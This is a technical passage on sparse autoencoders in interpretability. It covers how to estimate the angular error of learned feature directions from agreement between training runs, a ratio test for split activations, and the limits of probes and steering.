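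This suggests that classical dictionary learning does not have to fail with thousands of features. The amount of data may partly explain the different results. With a million inputs, a typical feature in the largest equal-frequency setting appears nearly 5,000 times, compared with about 10 times in the earlier experiment with 5,000 features. Choi and colleagues tried the earlier classical method in their settings but could not get stable results, so there is no direct comparison.

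On real models, they could measure only agreement between training runs. Averaged over two image models and two small language models, ConSDL's directions agreed at a cosine of 0.84, 1.9% better than the best SAE, and its activations agreed at a correlation of 0.78, 13.3% better than the best SAE.

They also tested the parts of the method separately. In Pythia-160M, with 12,288 latents and about 110 to 130 firing per input, per-sample inference was not enough.

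| Version | Variance explained | Agreement of directions | Agreement of activations | Latents that never fire | Near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-sample inference only | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 9,767 | 2,144 |
| With refitting | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0 | 3,191 |
| With the similarity penalty | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 8,652 | 239 |
| With both | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |

Without refitting, the dictionary update uses activations that the L1 penalty has made too small, and most of the latents stop firing. Refitting fixes this but leaves thousands of near-duplicate latents, which can split a feature's strength between them. The similarity penalty removes the duplicates. Agreement between runs then falls slightly, partly because duplicates inflate the score.

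The similarity penalty could itself cause angular error. If two features often appear together and their true directions have a cosine above the margin, the penalty pushes their latents apart. This effect would be hard to detect in the artificial data, because random directions in 768 dimensions rarely have a cosine that high.

One of the real examples is also ambiguous, because the ReLU SAE may have blended several features or ConSDL may have split one. In an image model, the ReLU SAE had a single latent for beer bottles. ConSDL had five latents with a cosine above 0.7 to it and about 0.5 to one another, covering details such as bottle necks and bubbles. If the ReLU latent were the average of those five directions, its cosine with each would be 0.77, which is consistent with blending. The five latents often fire on the same images, as they would if they shared one feature, but they respond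 to different parts of the image, which favours blending.

With 12,288 latents on Pythia-160M, ConSDL takes about 22 times as long as TopK, a standard SAE, to compute activations and 10 times as long to train. Its latents were also no better at detecting labelled concepts in text. Using the single best latent for each task, ConSDL scored 0.73 on Pythia-160M, the same as the best SAEs.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues found a small gain on a related test with Gemma-2-2B. Classifiers trained on activations from classical dictionary learning averaged 95.8% accuracy, compared with 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for the raw activations. Because these classifiers can combine many latents, the gain is weak evidence about any single latent.

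The artificial data used to test ConSDL also leave out correlation between features, a major cause of tilt, because the features fire independently. Better inference during training can bring the directions closer to the optimum of the training objective, but when features are correlated, that optimum may itself be tilted, as in Dorrell's analysis.

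## What can be concluded from a latent's activation in a real model?

Nobody knows the true feature directions in a language model, so nobody can measure θ there. Researchers can still compare separate training runs, check which latents' activations rise and fall together, and test a latent against labelled text or by editing the model's activations. Each method detects only some errors.

### What two training runs show about the angle

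Suppose a researcher trains two SAEs on the same activations from different random starting points and matches their latents. Let ψ be the angle between two matched directions. If both latents track the same feature, their angular errors add up to at least ψ, so at least one of the two directions is off by ψ/2 or more.

Estimating the likely error takes an extra assumption. If both errors have size θ and lean toward unit vectors u and u′, then

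cos ψ = cos² θ + sin² θ (u · u′).

In hundreds of dimensions, unrelated directions have an inner product close to zero, which leaves cos θ ≈ √(cos ψ).

| Cosine between runs | ψ | At least one latent is off by | θ if errors are equal and unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8.1° | 4.1° | 5.7° |
| 0.95 | 18.2° | 9.1° | 12.9° |
| 0.90 | 25.8° | 12.9° | 18.4° |
| 0.70 | 45.6° | 22.8° | 33.2° |

If two runs learn latents for the same feature and the cosine between them is 0.90, at least one of them is 12.9° or more from the feature's true direction, and each is probably off by about 18°. The last row matters because 0.70 is a common cutoff for saying that two runs found the same latent.

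With three runs, the errors no longer have to be equal. If they are unrelated, the cosine between runs 1 and 2 is cos θ_1 cos θ_2, and similarly for the other pairs, so

cos² θ_1 = cos ψ_12 · cos ψ_13 / cos ψ_23.

If the directions from runs 1 and 2 have a cosine similarity of 0.90, and the direction from run 3 has a cosine similarity of 0.80 with each of them, the first two are about 18° from the true direction and the third is about 33° from it.

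However, comparing runs cannot reveal an error that they all share, no matter how many runs there are. If u · u′ is 0.5, a cosine of 0.90 between runs corresponds to a θ of 27° instead of 18°. If u and u′ are identical, ψ is zero whatever θ is. Errors caused by the training objective are shared in this way. In the earlier hedging example, two well-trained runs would learn the same direction, with the same 13° error.

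A large ψ is also ambiguous. One run may have learned "dog" and the other "puppy", both exactly right.

### How often runs agree

Paulo and Belrose count a latent as shared if its encoder weights and decoder direction each have a cosine of at least 0.7 with those of a single latent in another run. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, require a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 with some latent in each of two other runs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, use the same cutoff and count how many of 95 other runs contain a match.

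| Source | Model | Latents | Latents that recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | 75% on average |
| Lim and colleagues, 64 latents firing | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | 64% |
| Lim and colleagues, 128 latents firing | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | 56% |
| Lim and colleagues, 256 latents firing | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | 3% |

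Paulo and Belrose also found that agreement falls as the dictionary grows or as more latents fire, and rises with longer training. The collapse at 256 firing latents makes sense because x has only 512 dimensions in Pythia-70M, and 256 latents can reconstruct it in many different ways.

Choosing L0 to maximise agreement between runs would be risky, though, because separate runs probably share much of the tilt that too low an L0 causes. The latents could then be reproducible but wrong. The decoder pairwise cosine is better suited to detecting this error.

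Shared training data and shared starting values can also inflate agreement between runs. All three studies trained their runs on identical data, so any tilt caused by the limits of that data appears in every run. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes the apparent stability of archetypal SAEs, which tie their directions to points derived from the data, to shared initialisation. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a large public collection, started from the same random seed. Matches between those SAEs are therefore weaker evidence than matches between independent runs.

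Latents that match in direction across runs also tend to match in activation. Lim and colleagues found that the activations of matched stable latents had a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. If the errors in the two runs are equal in size and unrelated, a correlation of 0.90 implies that each latent correlates at about 0.95 with the true strength. But correlation ignores scale, so a latent whose activation is always half its feature's strength would still correlate perfectly with that strength.

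Lim and colleagues found, contrary to their expectation, that latents with close neighbours in the same dictionary recur more often than isolated ones. Close neighbours also cause a small tilt in a learned direction to produce a large split in attribution. The most reproducible latents may therefore be among the most prone to split attribution.

Activations can also agree better than directions. Suvorikova and colleagues trained SAEs with 64 latents on TinyStories-1M, a small language model. Matched directions had an average cosine of 0.41, while matched activations had a similarity of 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. About 1% of latents had a counterpart with a direction cosine of at least 0.7, but about 30% had one with an activation similarity of at least 0.7.

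Much of the disagreement between runs involves latents that contribute little. In three larger models, Suvorikova and colleagues found that latents holding about 10% of the total squared activation accounted for 28% to 40% of the disagreement. Gerasimov and colleagues found that switching off latents that almost never recur barely changes the reconstruction. These latents fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for latents that almost always recur.

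The directions of these unstable latents still span a similar subspace in every run, which suggests that each run divides the same region differently. If so, the combined contribution of a group of these latents is better supported than any single latent's activation. But the subspace is large, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, so finding a similar one in every run is only modest evidence that the runs share a region.

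*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues) argues that researchers should report agreement between runs alongside reconstruction and sparsity. Low agreement is a good reason to distrust a latent, but θ may still be large when agreement is high.

### A test for split activations

Split attribution is visible in the activations, because when two latents share one feature of strength z, both activations are proportional to z and their ratio stays fixed. In the earlier example, where the tilt is 10° and the latents are 30° apart, the exact fit gives activations of 0.68z and 0.35z, so the second is always 0.51 times the first.

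Under the lasso, which lowers both activations by λ/(1 + ρ), the ratio changes with z, but the relation is still a straight line:

a_2 = s a_1 − (1 − s) λ/(1 + ρ).

A one-pass encoder also gives a straight line while both latents fire, because each reading is a multiple of z plus a constant.

Latent 2 usually has its own feature too. If latent 2's direction is exactly right and its feature has strength z_2, the exact fit gives a_2 = s a_1 + z_2. Inputs with only the first feature lie on the line a_2 = s a_1 and inputs with both features lie above it, so a plot of a_2 against a_1 has a sharp, sloping lower edge. If the latents tracked separate features without a split, many inputs would have a strong a_1 and an a_2 of zero.

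A researcher could run the test as follows:

1. Choose two latents with overlapping decoder directions that often fire together.
2. Plot a_2 against a_1 for every input on which latent 1 fires strongly, including those on which latent 2 is silent.
3. Fit a line to the lower edge, for example to the 5th percentile of a_2 at each level of a_1.
4. Repeat on a different kind of text and check that the line stays the same.

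Strong activations give the clearest result. With 34 active features of strength 1 in 768 dimensions and random tilts of 10°, the other features add noise of about 0.07 to each activation in this pair of latents, twice the usual amount, because the two overlap so much.

The slope can also give an estimate of the tilt. If the feature lies between the two latents and in their plane, the exact fit implies

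tan θ = s sin φ / (1 + s cos φ),

where φ is the angle between the latents. With s = 0.51 and φ = 30°, this returns 10°. The sum a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2 then points along the feature and can serve as a corrected direction. With a one-pass encoder, the slope also depends on the encoder weights, so the researcher should first refit the activations to x by least squares.

The main false positive is a pair of features whose strengths are proportional. If one feature always appears at half the strength of another, x moves along a single line, as it would for one feature. No analysis of those activations can tell the two cases apart. Till (2024) argues in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* that an L1 penalty makes an SAE more likely to give such a combination its own latent, which would hide the two features. Their strengths may not be proportional in a different kind of text, which is the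 reason for the fourth step.

Two other false positives are easier to handle. If strengths barely vary, any two latents that fire together will have a nearly constant ratio, so the test needs a wide range of strengths. All strengths also rise together on inputs with longer activation vectors, but dividing each activation by the length of x removes this effect.

The test can also miss real splits, because when slots are scarce, two latents for the same feature may fire only on different inputs.

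### What different readings can support

Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature. The claim that a feature can be read from x is weaker than the claim that its direction has been identified, and neither shows that the model uses the feature. A latent's activation usually supports only the weakest of these claims, and how well it does so depends on what else is active.

An activation is most trustworthy when it is strong and no neighbouring latent is strongly active. At a cosine of 0.90 between the learned and true directions, a leaking feature must be about twice as strong as the latent's own feature to produce the same reading, and a feature that strong would normally activate its own latent too. The main exception is a feature with no latent of its own, which is common in narrow dictionaries.

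A researcher can check a latent's label with an intervention, by subtracting a_i w_i from x and seeing whether the model's output changes as the label predicts. This removes everything along w_i, including any part that belongs to other features, so a change in the output doesn't prove that the direction is exact. The researcher should also test the latent itself rather than a similar one, because two latents with almost parallel directions can have opposite effects on the output if later layers ignore the part they share, as Suvorikova and colleagues prove.

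A weak activation beside a strong neighbour is much less reliable, because leakage from the neighbour could explain all of it. Regressing out the neighbour can help. The activation of the earlier "dog" latent is 0.90 times the dog strength plus 0.44 times the cat strength. On photographs without dogs, regressing it on the activation of an accurate "cat" latent gives a slope of 0.44. For a small dog beside a large cat, subtracting 0.44 times the cat latent's activation lowers the dog latent's activation from 0.80 to 0.36, exactly its value for the small dog alone.

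Without labels, the regression can remove too much. If dogs and cats tend to appear together, their real association raises the slope above 0.44. A remainder near zero then means only that the "dog" latent's activation is close to what the "cat" latent's activation predicts. The lower edge of the plot gives a better slope, since dog strengths cannot be negative.

How much a researcher can infer from a silent latent depends on how common the feature is. Suppose a feature appears on 5% of inputs, and its latent's precision and recall are both 0.88, as for the best SAEs on SynthSAEBench. When the latent is silent, the chance that the feature is present falls from 5% to about 0.6%. But a monitor based on that latent would still miss 12% of the inputs that contain the feature. Absorption makes this worse by concentrating the misses on particular inputs, as in the earlier example of "short".

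Real SAEs also leave out information that x contains. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a linear map from x could predict about half of the SAE's error vector. They infer that SAEs mostly fail to learn large linear subspaces. Tilted directions could also make part of the error linearly predictable, because a tilted latent leaves a residual proportional to its feature's strength.

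A researcher can check an inactive latent by training a supervised probe on x. If the probe detects the feature where the latent is inactive, the latent has missed it. If the probe fails, that is weaker evidence that the feature is absent, because a linear probe can read a feature poorly even when a nonlinear readout recovers it. Shi and colleagues describe two features stored in opposite directions along one dimension. As the features become rarer, a readout that sets negative values to zero recovers both almost perfectly, while the best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance. A linear classifier with a well-placed threshold would still detect either feature when it appears alone, so the problem mainly affects probes that estimate a feature's strength.

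The number of latents that fire is weak evidence of how many features are active. Under TopK, the researcher sets this number. Under other activation rules, it depends on the sparsity penalty or the thresholds, and feature splitting raises it while absorption lowers it. Comparing counts between inputs is also doubtful, because one very strong feature with a misaligned latent can activate many other latents. Merging latents that pass the ratio test and repeating the count at several thresholds would at least show how sensitive the count is to these choices.

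A correlation between two latents' activations can also come from errors in the SAE's directions. Suppose two perpendicular features vary independently with equal variance, latent i tilts toward feature j by θ, and latent j is exact. Ignoring thresholds, the latents' activations have a correlation of sin θ if each latent is read on its own, and −sin θ if both are fitted together. A tilt of 10° creates a correlation of ±0.17 between the latents of two unrelated features, and a cosine of 0.90 between latent i and its true feature creates one of ±0.44. To test whether two concepts really occur together, researchers should label both in a sample of text, by hand or with separately trained probes.

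### Why probe scores cannot isolate the angle

In the Gemma-2-2B comparison described earlier, classifiers trained on a TopK SAE's activations were slightly less accurate than classifiers trained on the raw activations. Such scores depend on many things besides θ, so they don't measure how wrong the latents' directions are.

A classifier that uses all the latents can undo a tilt in their directions. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a set of perpendicular directions that span a subspace. Rotating the whole set changes every latent's activation but not the reconstruction, and every linear probe on the old activations has a counterpart on the new ones that makes identical predictions. With a 26° rotation, each latent could pick up 44% of another feature without any loss in the probe's accuracy.

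Their experiments with Pythia-160M show a similar difference. They repeatedly trained the model on its own output, then fine-tuned the original SAE on the changed model. Probes that used all the latents recovered, but probes limited to the best few latents remained worse than in a control model trained on real text. The information was still there but had spread across more latents. Tilt, splitting, or changes in the model could have caused this.

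Even a probe limited to one latent may not reveal a tilt in that latent's direction, because the probe's threshold is fitted. If the latent's own feature is never weak when present, the threshold can sit above the activation that leaks in from other features.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents with a strict match in the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. The accuracy of the best single latent on labelled concepts stayed broadly the same, even though the directions changed a great deal.

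Korznikov and colleagues, cited by Shi and colleagues, found that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests. High average scores for automatic descriptions also do not guarantee that an SAE has recovered features the model learned and uses, as Heap et al. (2026) conclude in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

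The angle between a latent and a probe doesn't reliably measure the latent's angular error, because the probe may not point along the true feature direction d_i. If a second feature has a cosine of 0.5 with d_i, a probe that doesn't respond to that feature must point at least 30° away from d_i. A latent perfectly aligned with d_i would then appear to be at least 30° off.

The GPT-2 audit described earlier relied on the difference between average activations with and without a concept, which has another bias. Suppose a second, perpendicular feature appears with probability q_1 when the concept is present and q_0 when it is absent, and both features have strength 1. The difference is then d_1 + (q_1 − q_0) d_2, which tilts toward the second feature by an angle whose tangent is q_1 − q_0. The hedged latent in the earlier derivation has the same tilt, so the two directions would match perfectly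 and share the same error.

### Using latents that are somewhat wrong

Many uses of SAEs don't need accurate activations. A researcher exploring a model may only want suggestions about what it represents. If a latent fires on legal citations, the researcher has a reason to collect labelled citations and test whether the model uses the concept. A spurious activation may waste the researcher's time, but it doesn't affect the result of that separate test.

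For exploration, missing features are a bigger problem than features with inaccurate directions. Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAE training runs on Pythia-160M and found that about 35% of latents appeared in only one run. Some of these latents had clear descriptions, including one for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Training several SAEs therefore produces more candidate features, and the latents that recur are a sensible place to start.

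Steering, which means adding a multiple of w_i to x to change the model's behaviour, also still works when w_i is moderately tilted. Adding c w_i moves x by c cos θ along the true direction and c sin θ perpendicular to it. At a cosine of 0.90, x moves 90% as far along the true direction as it would with no tilt. The perpendicular movement is 0.44 c, which may do little harm if it is spread across many unrelated features. It could instead lie along a single other feature, so the researcher should check for side effects as well as the intended change.
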